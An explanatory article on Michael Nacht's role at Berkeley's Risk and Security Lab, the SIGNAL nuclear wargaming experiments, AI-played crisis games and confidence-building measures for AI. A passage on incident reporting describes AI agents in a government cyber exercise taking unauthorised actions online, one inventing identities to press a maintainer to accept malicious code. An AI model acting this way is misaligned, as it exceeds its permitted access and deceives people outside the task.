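# Michael Nacht and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab

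## Who Michael Nacht is and what position he held at the lab

Michael Nacht (born 1942) is an American specialist on nuclear weapons policy. He joined the faculty of the University of California, Berkeley, in 1998 and served as an Assistant Secretary of Defense in 2009 and 2010. The Berkeley Risk and Security Lab is a research group at the university's Goldman School of Public Policy. It studies nuclear weapons, new military technology and the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). Andrew Reddie, a Berkeley scholar of technology and security, launched it in 2022.

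The main evidence tying Nacht to the lab is *Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, an undated web page by Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving and was the lab's first major funder. In explaining its grant, the charity wrote that Reddie would lead the lab with three faculty directors, including Nacht. The other two were Janet Napolitano, a former Secretary of Homeland Security and former president of the University of California, and Chris Hoofnagle, faculty director of the Berkeley Center for Law & Technology and co-author of a book on law and quantum technology.

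The funder's only stated reason for welcoming all three was its belief that their experience in policy debates would improve the lab's chances of success. On its page, the funder did not describe a faculty director's duties, say how long the appointments would last or explain how the three would share the work with Reddie. At American universities, a faculty director may closely supervise a centre's research, or may only give occasional advice and lend their name to the centre. The funder did not specify which of these Nacht had agreed to do.

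### The career behind the choice

Michael Nacht earned a degree in aeronautics and astronautics at New York University and worked on missile aerodynamics for NASA, according to the White House biography that Inside Defense reprinted when President Obama nominated him to a Pentagon post. He then earned master's degrees in statistics and in operations research (the mathematics of planning and allocating resources), followed by a doctorate in political science from Columbia University in 1973. He spent the next eleven years at Harvard, where he was a founding co-editor of the journal *International Security*.

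Nacht's first senior post in arms control was under President Clinton, as an assistant director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency from 1994 to 1997. This was then the US government's separate agency for negotiating limits on weapons. He led its work on nuclear reduction talks with Russia and opened nuclear arms control talks with China. He also attended five of Clinton's summit meetings, four with Boris Yeltsin and one with Jiang Zemin. Berkeley hired him in 1998, and he was dean of the Goldman School until 2008. While dean, he served on a Pentagon advisory committee on threat reduction and consulted for the Sandia and Lawrence Livermore national laboratories. Both laboratories work on the US nuclear arsenal and later joined Berkeley in the Project on Nuclear Gaming, the wargaming project that Nacht helped to lead.

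The Pentagon post was Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs. Nacht held it from 2009 to 2010, according to his biography in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. *Michael Nacht* (2011), the public broadcaster KQED's introduction to an interview that April, also gives 2010 as the year he stepped down. In *Assistant Secretary of Defense for Global Strategic Affairs*, the U.S. Department of Defense described a newly configured office that made policy on nuclear forces, missile defence, cyber security, space and countering weapons of mass destruction. The office was in charge of three large reviews that Congress had ordered, on nuclear posture, missile defence and space. It was also drafting the department's cyber strategy and the policy for setting up Cyber Command, the military's new headquarters for operations on computer networks.

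It is harder to say how much of this Nacht did himself. The California Council on Science and Technology (CCST), of which he was then a council member, credited him with a "key role" in the nuclear and missile defence reviews, the cyber strategy and the National Space Policy. It added that he had chaired the High Level Group, which shapes NATO's nuclear weapons policy. Biographies of this sort usually rely on information from their subjects, but the department's account of the office lists nearly the same tasks, so the claim is at least consistent with the job.

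That portfolio probably explains the choice of Nacht better than anything else in his career, and his former Pentagon title is the only past post that the funder mentioned. The lab was founded to study how new technology affects the risk of war between major powers, and its questions seldom fall within one department. An attack on the computers that control an early-warning satellite, for instance, involves cyber security, space policy and nuclear deterrence, and for about a year Nacht had run an office responsible for all three. AI was not on the department's list. UC Berkeley's *Goldman School of Public Policy*, the school's entry in the university guide for 2022–23, also omits it from his fields, which it lists as national security and international relations, science and technology policy, and the management of complex organisations.

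### How the lab began

Reddie was early in his career when he launched the lab. He had finished his doctorate at Berkeley in 2019, according to Sandia National Laboratories' *Andrew Reddie*, and had held positions at Sandia and at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research. Founders Pledge provided $1.86 million in seed funding. It did not recommend further grants at the time, though it thought the lab could absorb significantly more money in later years.

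The charity supported the grant partly because it regarded the lab as one of the few non-governmental organisations to focus explicitly on emerging risks from advanced military technology. It feared that armed forces could lose control of such technology if they managed it badly. It also cited earlier work by people affiliated with the lab. They had worked with the State Department on the risks of integrating AI into nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which comprises the people, procedures and equipment through which a state detects attacks and orders or withholds nuclear use. They had also helped to shape the Project on Nuclear Gaming, and had worked with the United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research on confidence-building measures for military AI, such as hotlines or exchanges of information that lower the risk of conflict through misunderstanding. The charity did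 not specify which of these people had done which work, so its list does not show what Nacht himself contributed.

In NC3, software that sorts radar and satellite data faster than human analysts could give a president a few more minutes to decide. But if it mistakes a flock of birds or a research rocket for an incoming missile, the president may spend those minutes preparing to retaliate for an attack that never happened. Analysts judge the use of such software by its effect on strategic stability, a condition in which nuclear-armed states have little incentive to strike first or to race for more arms. They also ask whether it makes escalation to a more violent or dangerous level of conflict more likely.

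Evidence on such questions is scarce because no two states have ever fought a nuclear war with each other. Policymakers therefore rely on wargames, exercises in which people make the decisions of the parties to a simulated conflict. Wargaming has been one of Reddie's specialities from the start.

The charity also funded the lab because it expected the lab to train people for posts in government, the national laboratories and technology companies, and it counted this "field-building" as part of what it was paying for. It also expected the lab to criticise government programmes when they deserved it, and saw this as an advantage over research centres that depend on federal money. As an example, it cited Reddie's work on hypersonic missiles, which fly at more than five times the speed of sound and can manoeuvre in flight. Reddie had argued that policymakers exaggerated and misunderstood the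 trends in these weapons.

The advantage of private seed money is real but smaller than it sounds. The Energy Department's Nuclear Science and Security Consortium has also supported Reddie's work, alongside private foundations, according to his biography in the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance's *BISG Annual Report 2024* (2024). According to the same report, the lab runs crisis exercises for US military and security officials. In April 2023 the institute, which is the lab's parent body, signed a research agreement with the Federal Bureau of Investigation and named the lab as one of the campus groups the partnership would involve. These ties need not stop a scholar from criticising the government, but the lab had official partners and clients within about a year of opening, and private seed money does not remove the pressure that comes with them.

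Christian Ruhl, an applied researcher at the charity funding the lab, was to sit on the lab's external advisory board to help keep it true to its mission.

### The parent institute and the research programme

The lab's parent body appears under two names, which almost certainly refer to the same organisation at different times. Founders Pledge wrote that the lab would sit within Napolitano's Center for Security in Politics and be affiliated with both the Goldman School and the School of Information. By April 2024 the lab belonged to the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance, whose founder and faculty director was also Napolitano. It is less clear which name is current, because Sandia's biography of Reddie and *Andrew Reddie*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, both use Center for Security in Politics and are undated. Cameron Tracy, a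 senior research scholar at the lab, places it in the Goldman School without mentioning either name.

The lab states in *About Berkeley Risk and Security Lab*, on the university's open-access repository eScholarship, that it aims to bring academic research on technology and security to policymakers worldwide and to serve as a common resource for the campus, other scholars, government and business. The Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance sorts the lab's projects into three research areas in its 2024 report.

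Defence analysis and strategy is the most traditional of them. It included a study of how Australia, Britain and the United States were carrying out their AUKUS security pact, and a wargaming project on how an adversary might drive allies apart. Other projects dealt with the Chinese military's internal politics, Russian forces, undersea sensors and producing plutonium cores for nuclear warheads.

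The lab's research area called technology, governance and (inter)national security covered arms control. This work began with doubts about whether existing arrangements would last, including New START, the treaty that capped US and Russian long-range nuclear forces and was due to expire in 2026. Researchers studied the prospects for arms control with Russia and China and the different ways states withdraw from agreements. The lab's work on AI governance was also based mainly in this area, although all three areas included AI projects.

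In its work on industrial policy and strategic competition, the lab studied how governments use subsidies, export controls and other economic tools to get ahead in technology. Topics ranged from the nuclear power industry to the role of commercial space companies in war.

Much of this agenda, especially the nuclear and arms control projects, is close to Nacht's old responsibilities. The overlap makes him seem a sensible choice of director, but it does not show that he set the agenda, and the institute did not credit him with any of the projects.

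### How firm the evidence for the directorship is

The funder wrote that Reddie and the faculty directors "will" lead the lab, so its page describes a plan. The page also mentions Napolitano's seat on President Biden's Intelligence Advisory Board, to which Biden appointed her in 2022, so it can hardly be older than that year and probably dates from around the launch. The charity had talked with the lab's affiliates and outside experts before committing the money, and it is unlikely to have got the directors' names wrong. Other parts of the plan had been carried out by April 2024, when Reddie was running the lab and it was part of Napolitano's institute. Nacht therefore probably took up the title, though a dated list of directors from the lab itself would be much better evidence.

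In the 2024 report, the Berkeley Institute for Security and Governance listed under leadership and staff Reddie; Leah Walker, the lab's assistant director; Jane Darby Menton, the lab's research scholar; Ritwik Gupta, the AI policy fellow; Napolitano; and three of the institute's other officers. Nacht's absence means little, because the list covers the institute's staff and also omits Hoofnagle.

The report describes Reddie as "founder and faculty director" of the lab. Napolitano's entry lists her posts at length, including her corporate boards, but no directorship of the lab. Perhaps the arrangement with three senior directors had lapsed by 2024 or had never been prominent enough to mention. Nacht's name is also absent from the by-lines that the report prints for 22 publications by the institute and the lab, although one of these reads only "Reddie et al."

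Nacht's own biographies do not establish what position he held at the lab. The one in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists lists a book he published in December 2021 and omits the lab, but it may well have been written before the lab existed.

His current position at the university is also uncertain. UC Berkeley's 2022–23 guide lists him as Thomas and Alison Schneider Professor of Public Policy, among the active faculty rather than the emeritus professors. But parts of that list were already out of date, since it names Henry Brady as dean and David Wilson as "incoming dean", while the guide's contact details name Wilson as dean. The public record described here does not make clear whether Nacht has since retired, or whether he still holds any title at the lab.

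## The nuclear wargaming experiments that Nacht helped lead

The evidence is much firmer for what Nacht did in the Project on Nuclear Gaming, which built wargames to collect data on how nuclear conflicts escalate. A timeline in *Experimental Wargaming at Sandia National Laboratories* (Reinhardt, Lakkaraju and Armenta, 2023) appears to show the project running from October 2017 to March 2020, ending about two years before Reddie launched the lab.

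In the Berkeley press release *Bringing out the science of wargames*, Vu (2019) named Nacht as the project's principal investigator, with Sheryl Hingorani of Sandia and Wes Spain of Livermore as co-principal investigators. According to Vu, Nacht helped bring about the collaboration with the two national laboratories and used his nuclear policy experience to help structure the game and analyze the data. His earlier consulting for both laboratories presumably made the partnership easier to arrange. Nacht said in the release that wargaming had so far involved "a great deal of theory and very little data", and that researchers would now have the data as well.

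Berkeley led the project, Sandia supplied game technology and experience in systems analysis, and Livermore's Center for Global Security Research advised on weapons effects and hosted workshops, according to Lakkaraju and Reddie's *Experimental wargaming and quantitative analysis* (2019). The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a philanthropic foundation, funded the project as part of a group of grants on emerging technology and nuclear risk, according to SIGNAL Magazine's *Researchers Add Data Science to Art of Wargames*.

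Nacht co-wrote two of the project's papers. *Next-generation wargames* (Reddie, Goldblum and colleagues, 2018), a short article in *Science*, argued that cheap game-building software and cloud computing had made it possible to run wargames as large experiments. Nacht was the fifth of its six authors. *Experimental Wargaming with SIGNAL* (Letchford, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, 2022) explained how the team had designed its main game. The first eight of its 23 authors are out of alphabetical order, which suggests a ranking by contribution, while the other fifteen, including Nacht, are listed alphabetically.

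Nacht was not an author of the paper that reported the main experimental results, although he was among those thanked in it for their comments. He therefore seems to have organised and advised the project, while colleagues and the students who programmed the online game did most of the detailed work.

### Why the project needed hundreds of games

In a traditional seminar wargame, officials and officers play through a scenario together, and referees decide what happens after each move. This can expose options that planners missed. But if the players fire a nuclear weapon, nobody can tell whether the scenario, the referees or the personalities in the room led them to do it, because organisers seldom repeat a game exactly.

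In an experimental wargame, researchers run the same game many times, varying a single feature to measure its effect on players' choices. They assign players to versions at random, use fixed rules instead of referees, and record every game in the same way.

A hypothetical example shows why the number of games matters. Suppose players use nuclear weapons in 30 of 100 games that include a new weapon, and in 20 of 100 games without it. The difference is 10 percentage points, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit such a result, runs from about −2 to +22 points, so the weapon might have no effect. If the researchers play 1,000 games of each kind and get the same rates, the interval narrows to between about 6 and 14 points, and they can be fairly confident that the weapon makes nuclear use more likely. Playing ten times as many games makes the estimate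 only about three times as precise.

### How SIGNAL works

SIGNAL, short for Strategic Interaction Game between Nuclear Armed Lands, began as a board game and went online for the public in May 2019. Three players each run a fictional country (Green, Purple or Orange) on a map of hexagonal spaces. Small neutral states lie between the three countries. Letchford and colleagues described four resources. Oil and iron make certain actions cheaper, precious metal raises a country's income, and food supports its population. Green and Purple have nuclear weapons, but each lacks either oil or iron. Orange has no nuclear weapons but gets a bonus point and a surplus of both oil and iron, so the nuclear powers have a reason to court it.

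Each of the three players aims to build the most infrastructure, control the most resources and lose the least home territory. The game scores them relative to each other, and whoever has the most points after five rounds wins. Two players can gain at the expense of the third, so alliances make sense even though only one country can win.

Each round has three phases. In the signalling phase, all players act at once, placing up to twelve tokens on spaces where they might act and laying up to eight action cards face down. The back of each card shows whether it is nuclear, conventional or for building, but not the exact action. Players pay for each card they lay, even if they never use it, so making a threat costs money. There are more tokens than cards, so some tokens must be bluffs. Meanwhile, players can trade, negotiate and threaten each other.

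In the resolution phase, players take turns in a random order. On each turn, a player can either match one card to one token and carry out the action, or pass. The phase ends once all three players have passed. In the upkeep phase, the players or the computer work out each country's resources, income, population and score.

All players can build, defend territory, and attack by land, sea, missile or computer network. The experiment varies the nuclear arsenal. In the control games, Green and Purple have only high-yield nuclear weapons, each of which permanently destroys six spaces. In the treatment games, they also have two kinds of tailored nuclear weapons, designed for limited effects. One is a precise, low-yield weapon that permanently destroys a single space. The other produces an electromagnetic pulse that disables the infrastructure on a space for one round.

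The designers attached no special penalty to nuclear use, because a penalty would have influenced the choice they wanted to study. A nuclear strike costs about as much as other military action, and only the players can retaliate or treat nuclear use as taboo. Some players proposed no-first-use agreements or offered to protect an ally with their own nuclear weapons.

The online game logs every token, card and action, with its timing, including cards that a player laid and then withdrew, which may show that a rival's threat worked. It saves the chat messages, and players fill in a questionnaire on their age, gender, location, politics and knowledge of national security. In the board game, players wrote down their own moves, and much of the conversation went unrecorded. A board game took about four hours and an online game about one, which helps explain why the team had 447 usable online games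 but only 32 board games by December 2019. *SIGNAL Game Manual*, by Lakkaraju, Epifanovskaya and colleagues, sets out the full rules so that others can repeat the experiment.

### What the experiment found about tailored weapons

Strategists have argued since the 1950s over whether smaller nuclear weapons make nuclear war less likely. Supporters think small weapons deter better because an enemy is more likely to believe a threat to use one than a threat to destroy a city. Opponents fear that leaders will be less reluctant to use a weapon that kills fewer civilians, and that an enemy unable to tell what kind of missile is coming may assume the worst. The dispute revived in 2018, when the US government announced a new low-yield warhead for its submarines.

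Reddie and Goldblum (2023), in *Evidence of the unthinkable*, tested the question with 425 games of SIGNAL, 209 in the control condition and 216 with tailored weapons. The team recruited players from a Berkeley laboratory for social science experiments, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and wherever else it could. For comparison, 208 people took a survey in which they advised a national leader on a rival's planned military base, a cyber attack of unknown origin, and a nuclear threat. They could recommend as many responses as they liked. The published regression results correspond to the following rates.

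| Outcome | Without tailored weapons | With tailored weapons |
|---|---|---|
| Wargame: any nuclear use | 73% of games | 73% of games |
| Wargame: any nuclear use, leaving out the final round | 61% | 66% |
| Survey: recommended any nuclear use | 33% of respondents | 64% of respondents |
| Survey: recommended high-yield nuclear use | 33% | 20% |

In the wargame, tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use (the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it does not) by only 2%. Bethany Goldblum, a nuclear engineer at Berkeley, said in Popular Science's *How a video game could help us better understand nuclear war* that the margin of error was "plus or minus 20 percent" and that the team could not really say much without more data. That margin is only about one standard error. A 95% interval runs from roughly 8 percentage points less nuclear use to 9 points more, so the experiment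 could easily have missed an effect that would matter a great deal in a real crisis.

Players knew which round was last and could fire in it without fear of retaliation. When Reddie and Goldblum excluded that round, tailored weapons raised the odds of nuclear use by 24%, but the effect was still not statistically significant.

The result was much stronger in the survey, where the share of respondents who recommended nuclear use roughly doubled when they had tailored weapons. Reddie and Goldblum write that these respondents were about three times as likely to use nuclear weapons, but that figure describes odds, and the coefficient in their table implies odds nearly four times as high. The effect weakened as respondents had to commit themselves. Only 15% of those with tailored weapons ranked a nuclear strike as their first choice, against 9% of those without, a difference that was not statistically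 significant.

Reddie and Goldblum also concluded that players and survey respondents used low-yield weapons in place of high-yield ones. The survey supports this fairly clearly, since recommendations of high-yield use fell from 33% to 20%. In the wargame, the odds of high-yield use fell by only about a tenth, which could easily be due to chance, so almost all the evidence for the conclusion comes from the survey.

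It is unclear why the two methods disagreed. The survey may have exaggerated the effect, because respondents with tailored weapons had three nuclear options instead of one, and so more chances to choose one. The wargame may have hidden an effect, because players used nuclear weapons in most games anyway. Reinhardt and colleagues suggested that equal arsenals may have cancelled each other out, or that having nuclear weapons at all matters more than having a particular kind. They also reported that, among games with fighting, those with tailored weapons generally escalated faster, but they labelled this analysis preliminary and for illustration only.

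Among the 850 players with nuclear weapons, women were less likely than men to use them first, whereas earlier survey research had found women just as hawkish as men. The difference was statistically significant, but Reddie and Goldblum tested several player characteristics at once, and one such result can easily arise by chance. The finding needs to be replicated before anyone relies on it.

### Whether players behave like leaders

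The best-known criticism of the project came from researchers at the RAND Corporation, an American policy research organisation. Their paper, *Applying wargames to real-world policies* (Oberholtzer, Doll and colleagues, 2019), appeared in *Science* as a response to the 2018 article. According to Popular Science, they argued in part that games with members of the public are of little use because only experts in geopolitics can show how people behave in an international conflict. A library catalogue lists Nacht and his five co-authors on the 2018 article after the RAND authors, so the journal probably printed a reply from Nacht's group alongside the criticism.

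Reddie later told Popular Science that the critics might be right, but that "it's a testable theory" for which they had no data. SIGNAL offers a partial test. Reddie and Goldblum found that overall nuclear use differed only negligibly with the number of players who had a degree, a security job or knowledge of nuclear issues. But games with more players from national security backgrounds were significantly more likely to involve high-yield weapons. Neither result settles the matter, because few people with a security job have advised a president in a crisis. Researchers can recruit experts in useful numbers, though. *Human vs. Machine*, which compared people and AI language models in a fictional crisis between the United States and China, drew on 107 national security experts.

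Even serious players risk only points, which is probably a bigger problem than who the players are. Players used nuclear weapons in nearly three-quarters of SIGNAL games, while no state has used one in war since 1945. Letchford and colleagues saw some players provoke others for fun or fire nuclear weapons at random.

Supporters of the method can answer that an experiment measures the difference between two versions of a game, which may be informative even if players are far too ready to use nuclear weapons in both. This works only if whatever the game leaves out would affect both versions equally, and here it probably would not. Opponents of tailored weapons worry that lower civilian casualties will weaken leaders' moral restraint. Players who lose only points have little such restraint, so a smaller weapon can hardly weaken it. SIGNAL also does not capture the fear that an enemy will mistake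 a conventional missile for a nuclear one, because the backs of the cards show which is which. The lack of an effect in SIGNAL is therefore weak evidence that tailored weapons are safe.

The fictional map has a similar problem. The designers invented countries so that players would respond to the situation rather than act out their idea of Russia or the United States. In early tests, even a slight resemblance to real countries changed how people played. Reddie, Booth and colleagues (2023) recalled in *Wargames as Data* that players treated a large country at the top of the map as "Russia" and the region to its west as "Europe", although the map had no such labels. The team then changed the countries' shapes and avoided the colour red. This must have reduced the bias, but players still bring ideas about war from news, films and other games.

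Reddie and colleagues described the underlying problem as a trade-off between analytical utility, realism and engagement. A simple game makes it easier to trace an effect to its cause, but it may leave out whatever drives real decisions. Adding detail makes the game more realistic but also gives players more reasons for each choice and can bore or confuse them. Bored players make careless moves, which makes the data less reliable. Games that people enjoy usually offer many choices, so researchers need to run more of them to detect any one effect.

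SIGNAL was simplified to make its results easier to analyse, which made it much less realistic. Reddie and colleagues argued that wargames still balance realism and ease of analysis better than surveys, which rarely make people face the consequences of their choices, or mathematical models, which often assume that everyone is rational. They recommended combining methods so that each makes up for the others' weaknesses. This is sensible, but policymakers would still need a way to decide which result to trust when a survey and a wargame disagree, as they did over tailored weapons.

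Two Livermore analysts, League and Dawson, have since made a broader criticism. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (2026), they wrote that most of the wargames they had reviewed that were described as analytic had too few controls and had not properly measured statistical significance or allowed for bias. SIGNAL does better on sample size and controls. But League and Dawson also pointed out that games push players towards action, whereas real leaders can often wait. Running more games cannot correct this bias, because every game has it.

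### Recent games with AI players

Experimental wargaming continued after the Project on Nuclear Gaming ended. Sandia reused SIGNAL's software for a game in which NATO staff practise reaching agreement in a crisis, and began work on another about deterring cyber attacks. The most striking recent results come from games without human players.

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, had three AI language models play each other in simulated nuclear crises. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games, and 76% reached threats of strategic nuclear attack, according to King's College London's *Artificial intelligence under nuclear pressure*. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Payne argued that models could play thousands of games across many scenarios, which would be prohibitively expensive with people. Using models would seem to solve the problem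 of small samples.

Reddie disagrees. In *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, Panda and Reddie (2026) argue that games between AI models provide evidence about AI models but very little about how people would handle a nuclear crisis. They suspect the models escalate because the writing on nuclear strategy they learn from deals much more with threats and resolve than with backing down. They prefer to have people make the decisions and to use AI to write scenarios, assist referees and sort through the notes afterwards.

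League and Dawson suggested another explanation after running three versions of a border crisis between two nuclear-armed countries, both played by AI. In the first version, the countries staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. In the second, the analysts gave one side new tactical nuclear weapons, and the countries again avoided war. The models started using nuclear weapons only in the third, when that side was explicitly instructed to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, which they said was too few to identify the cause.

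SIGNAL's players all have explicit goals and compete for points. If the pattern holds for people as well, the instruction to win may have driven so much of the nuclear use that the type of weapon made little difference. Researchers could check this by running SIGNAL with and without a points contest.

In *Play to prevent*, Rautenbach (2025) proposed using the method to study AI advisers. Governments are more likely to give AI an advisory role in nuclear decisions than to let it launch weapons, so he wants researchers to run the same crisis many times with human players, giving some of them an AI adviser and others none. This would keep the basic design of the SIGNAL experiment but replace the new weapon with the AI adviser.

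## The lab's workshops and policy studies on AI

Nacht wrote about the risks of new technology before the lab existed. *Strategic Latency* (Davis and Nacht, 2018) collects essays by scholars, former officials and business people on how technology could upset relations between states. Zachary Davis is a senior fellow at Livermore's Center for Global Security Research, which published the book and advised the Project on Nuclear Gaming.

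### Nacht's writing on emerging technology

Strategic latency is the potential of a technology to cause a large shift in the military or economic balance of power. Nacht, Davis and Ronald Lehman, a former director of the Livermore centre, used this definition in a 2014 volume. Nuclear technology is the classic case, since it provides medical treatment and electricity as well as bombs. The potential may go unused until somebody decides to exploit it. According to Davis and Nacht, this happened with drones when American officials armed the Predator, a surveillance aircraft, with Hellfire missiles.

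Nacht and Davis co-wrote the book's introduction, a chapter on terrorism and the conclusion. They argued that human motives and organisations matter more than the technology. They doubted that models could forecast how people would use an invention, and advised anyone assessing a foreign threat to "follow the people". The advice is sensible but too general to predict much, and they acknowledged that they had no comprehensive theory.

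In the terrorism chapter, Davis and Nacht asked whether new technology would let terrorists achieve strategic effects, meaning harm severe enough to shift the balance of power. Only a nuclear explosive clearly met this standard, and they reserved judgement on biological weapons. A 3D printer can make a gun but not the uranium or plutonium for a nuclear weapon. Miniature chemical reactors might help a group produce a modest amount of poison, but with no clear advantage over older methods. Drones might not carry enough material to have a strategic effect. Davis and Nacht thought terrorists would eventually acquire destructive cyber tools, but found it debatable whether the results would be strategic.

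Davis and Nacht had some grounds for scepticism. In 2008 a commission set up by Congress warned that terrorists would more likely than not use a weapon of mass destruction somewhere by the end of 2013. Davis and Nacht pointed out that the West had still not suffered a full-scale chemical or biological attack. But their conclusion depends heavily on the definition of "strategic". A "dirty bomb", which scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives, could do great economic damage to a city and still not qualify.

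On AI, Davis and Nacht mostly reported a disagreement among the book's contributors, without saying which side they favoured. Some contributors ranked AI among the most important latent technologies, while others doubted that the data were reliable enough for it to make predictions or run military operations. The group agreed that AI could create important new capabilities when combined with other technologies. For instance, swarms of AI-controlled vehicles with unconventional weapons might give an army an unprecedented advantage, though perhaps a smaller one than the atomic bomb did.

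The book came out more than four years before ChatGPT, and AI models have become far more capable since then, so it is a poor guide to what Nacht thinks of current systems. The doubt about data still applies to nuclear warning, however, because there are no examples to teach software what a nuclear attack looks like.

Davis and Nacht also thought that even the established international norms against chemical weapons and nuclear proliferation faced a difficult future, and that norms for newer technologies would be harder to establish as the great powers lost the will to enforce them. In its main study of AI, the lab looked for measures that might work under these conditions.

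### The workshop with OpenAI

In February 2023 the lab held a workshop with the Geopolitics Team at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. Shoker, Reddie and colleagues (2023) published the proceedings that August as *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence*. The paper is about foundation models, which developers train on vast amounts of data and can then adapt to many tasks.

The proceedings have 23 authors from ten organisations. Seven authors gave Berkeley or the lab as their affiliation, and the others included staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Hugging Face and several policy institutes. Nacht is not listed as an author or thanked for comments. Some participants chose to remain anonymous, so he may have attended, but the author list and acknowledgements give no reason to credit him with the findings.

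Participants heard presentations and then split into small groups to design possible measures. The authors contributed ideas, text or editing to the proceedings. This method has the advantage of bringing together engineers who know what the models can do and specialists who know why earlier agreements between rivals succeeded or failed. It can quickly produce a list of plausible options while the technology is still changing.

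The workshop cannot show that any of the options reduces the risk of war. Its results also depended on whom the organisers invited. None of the ten organisations was Chinese or Russian, although the measures would need the consent of America's rivals. The AI companies also had a commercial interest, since voluntary measures usually cost them less than regulation. An experimental wargame like those Nacht helped to lead could partly test the options, for example by giving half the groups of players a hotline and comparing how often each half escalated.

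Shoker and colleagues distinguished three ways AI could contribute to a conflict. A system may malfunction and cause an accident. Leaders or operators may use a working system badly and make a crisis worse. A state may also be unable to signal its intentions because nobody, including its own commanders, can be sure what its algorithms will do. The participants also worried about the spread of weapons and about interference with diplomacy.

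Fake media were a particular concern. In March 2022, a fake video circulated of President Zelenskyy telling Ukrainian soldiers to surrender. Shoker and colleagues expected more elaborate deceptions, such as a fake person who can hold a live conversation, or a series of forgeries released between real events to create a believable false history.

They left out cyber risks because they thought the subject already had its own body of law and diplomacy and deserved a separate forum. That was a reasonable way to limit a workshop, but the omission now looks like the study's largest gap, because some of the most serious AI incidents made public in 2026 involved models breaking into computer systems.

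### The six confidence-building measures

Confidence-building measures began in the Cold War. They are usually voluntary and easier to change or abandon than treaties, which makes them easier to agree on but also easier to ignore.

**Crisis hotlines.** Leaders can use a hotline to ask what has happened before they respond. When AI is involved, they may also need to find out whether a person or a machine was responsible. The participants proposed building on existing military hotlines, but these work only if the other side answers. During the crisis over a Chinese balloon that crossed the United States in February 2023, the Chinese military refused a call from the US defence secretary, Lloyd Austin. Shoker and colleagues cited researchers who thought that Chinese officers saw such contacts as a disadvantage, or feared being blamed for a mistake.

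The participants wanted a database of international security incidents involving foundation models, like those that airlines and hospitals use to learn from each other's accidents and near misses. They could not settle what should count as an incident, why anyone would report one, or how to check reports without exposing trade secrets and private data. They suggested anonymous reporting, trusted intermediaries and a body like the national teams that respond to computer emergencies.

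Public incident reports have since appeared. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, quoted a report from the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests AI models. The institute had run a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with several models. In ten runs, an AI agent took unauthorised action against real people or organisations on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unauthorised actions, and an OpenAI model whose misuse safeguards the testers had switched off took the other two. In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to press the maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused.

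The workshop's participants hoped for this kind of detail, but one government's decision to publish it does not yet create a system for sharing such information. In October 2026, 420 scientists signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026), which called for an international body to record failures to contain AI models, with compulsory reporting and eventual publication.

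**Model, transparency and system cards** describe what a model is for, where it fails and how it performed in safety tests. They reveal something about a model without giving outsiders access to it. OpenAI had already published one for GPT-4 in 2023, and the leading American companies now normally publish them for major releases. However, outsiders often cannot check them. A developer may describe the original model, while the public can use only a version with further safety training. A rival state might also exaggerate a military model's abilities to frighten an enemy, or understate them to hide an advantage.

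**Content provenance and watermarks.** A provenance record attaches information about a file's origin and later edits to the file, and cryptography can make tampering evident. A watermark is a hidden pattern in the content. In text, a model can favour certain unlikely word sequences that a detector later looks for. Both methods could help a government decide whether a threatening video is real. But paraphrasing can remove a watermark from text, and ordinary image compression can remove some watermarks from pictures. Forgers can also add a watermark to an authentic recording to make it look fake. Shoker and colleagues therefore suggested that states could commit, even unilaterally, to using these methods in their own diplomatic and security work. This would help authenticate official statements but do little against forgers who had made no such commitment.

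**Joint red-teaming and table-top exercises.** Red-teaming means testing a system or plan by having people try to make it fail. In a table-top exercise, participants talk through their response to an imagined emergency. Shoker and colleagues suggested modelling joint exercises on Locked Shields, a NATO-affiliated cyber exercise that drew over two thousand experts from 32 countries in 2022. A government can examine another country's AI, as the British institute has done with American models, but Britain and the United States are allies. Shoker and colleagues warned that rivals who distrust each other may struggle to organise even a simulation.

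**Dataset and evaluation sharing.** AI companies can exchange examples of dangerous requests that a model should refuse and the tests they use to check that it does. This especially helps small companies that cannot afford many outside experts. But US export law restricts the sharing of some weapons-related information, and developers can only train a model to refuse requests whose dangers they already know about.

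Governments would also benefit from sharing tests. *The AI Escalation Danger Trump and Xi Must Address*, published by the American think tank CSIS before the two presidents' meeting in May 2026, warned that Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, had a worrying tendency to escalate in national security settings. It urged the presidents to discuss common benchmarks for crisis management.

By late 2026, measures that a company or government could adopt alone had made more visible progress than those that required rival states to cooperate, but the cooperative measures matter more for preventing war.

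### How a false alarm might unfold

To see what a hotline or an incident report could contribute, suppose two nuclear powers, A and B, are in a dispute over an island. A uses an AI model to summarise satellite pictures and intercepted messages. The model mistakes pictures of last month's military exercise for new ones and reports that B is moving missile launchers out of their bases. A puts its bombers on alert. B's software detects the bombers and reports that A may be preparing to strike, so B disperses its launchers, which makes A's false report true. Each side now has evidence that the other is preparing for war.

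If A's defence minister calls B before alerting the bombers, B can say that its launchers have not moved. The denial alone should not reassure A much, because B would probably say the same if it were planning an attack. B needs to offer something A can check, such as leaving the launchers in the open until the next satellite passes. The call may also give A's analysts time to look at the original pictures and notice the dates.

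This can go wrong in many ways. B may not answer, or A may call only after the bombers are on alert. A may refuse to describe the evidence because doing so would reveal what its satellites can see. If convincing fake voices are common, B must also be able to verify who is calling.

An incident report would have to come earlier to help. If another user of the software had reported the same fault six months before, A could have required its analysts to check the date of every picture before raising an alert. But armed forces have a strong reason to keep such faults secret, since an enemy who knows about one can trigger it. Companies and civilian agencies are therefore more likely to share reports than the military users whose mistakes would be most dangerous.

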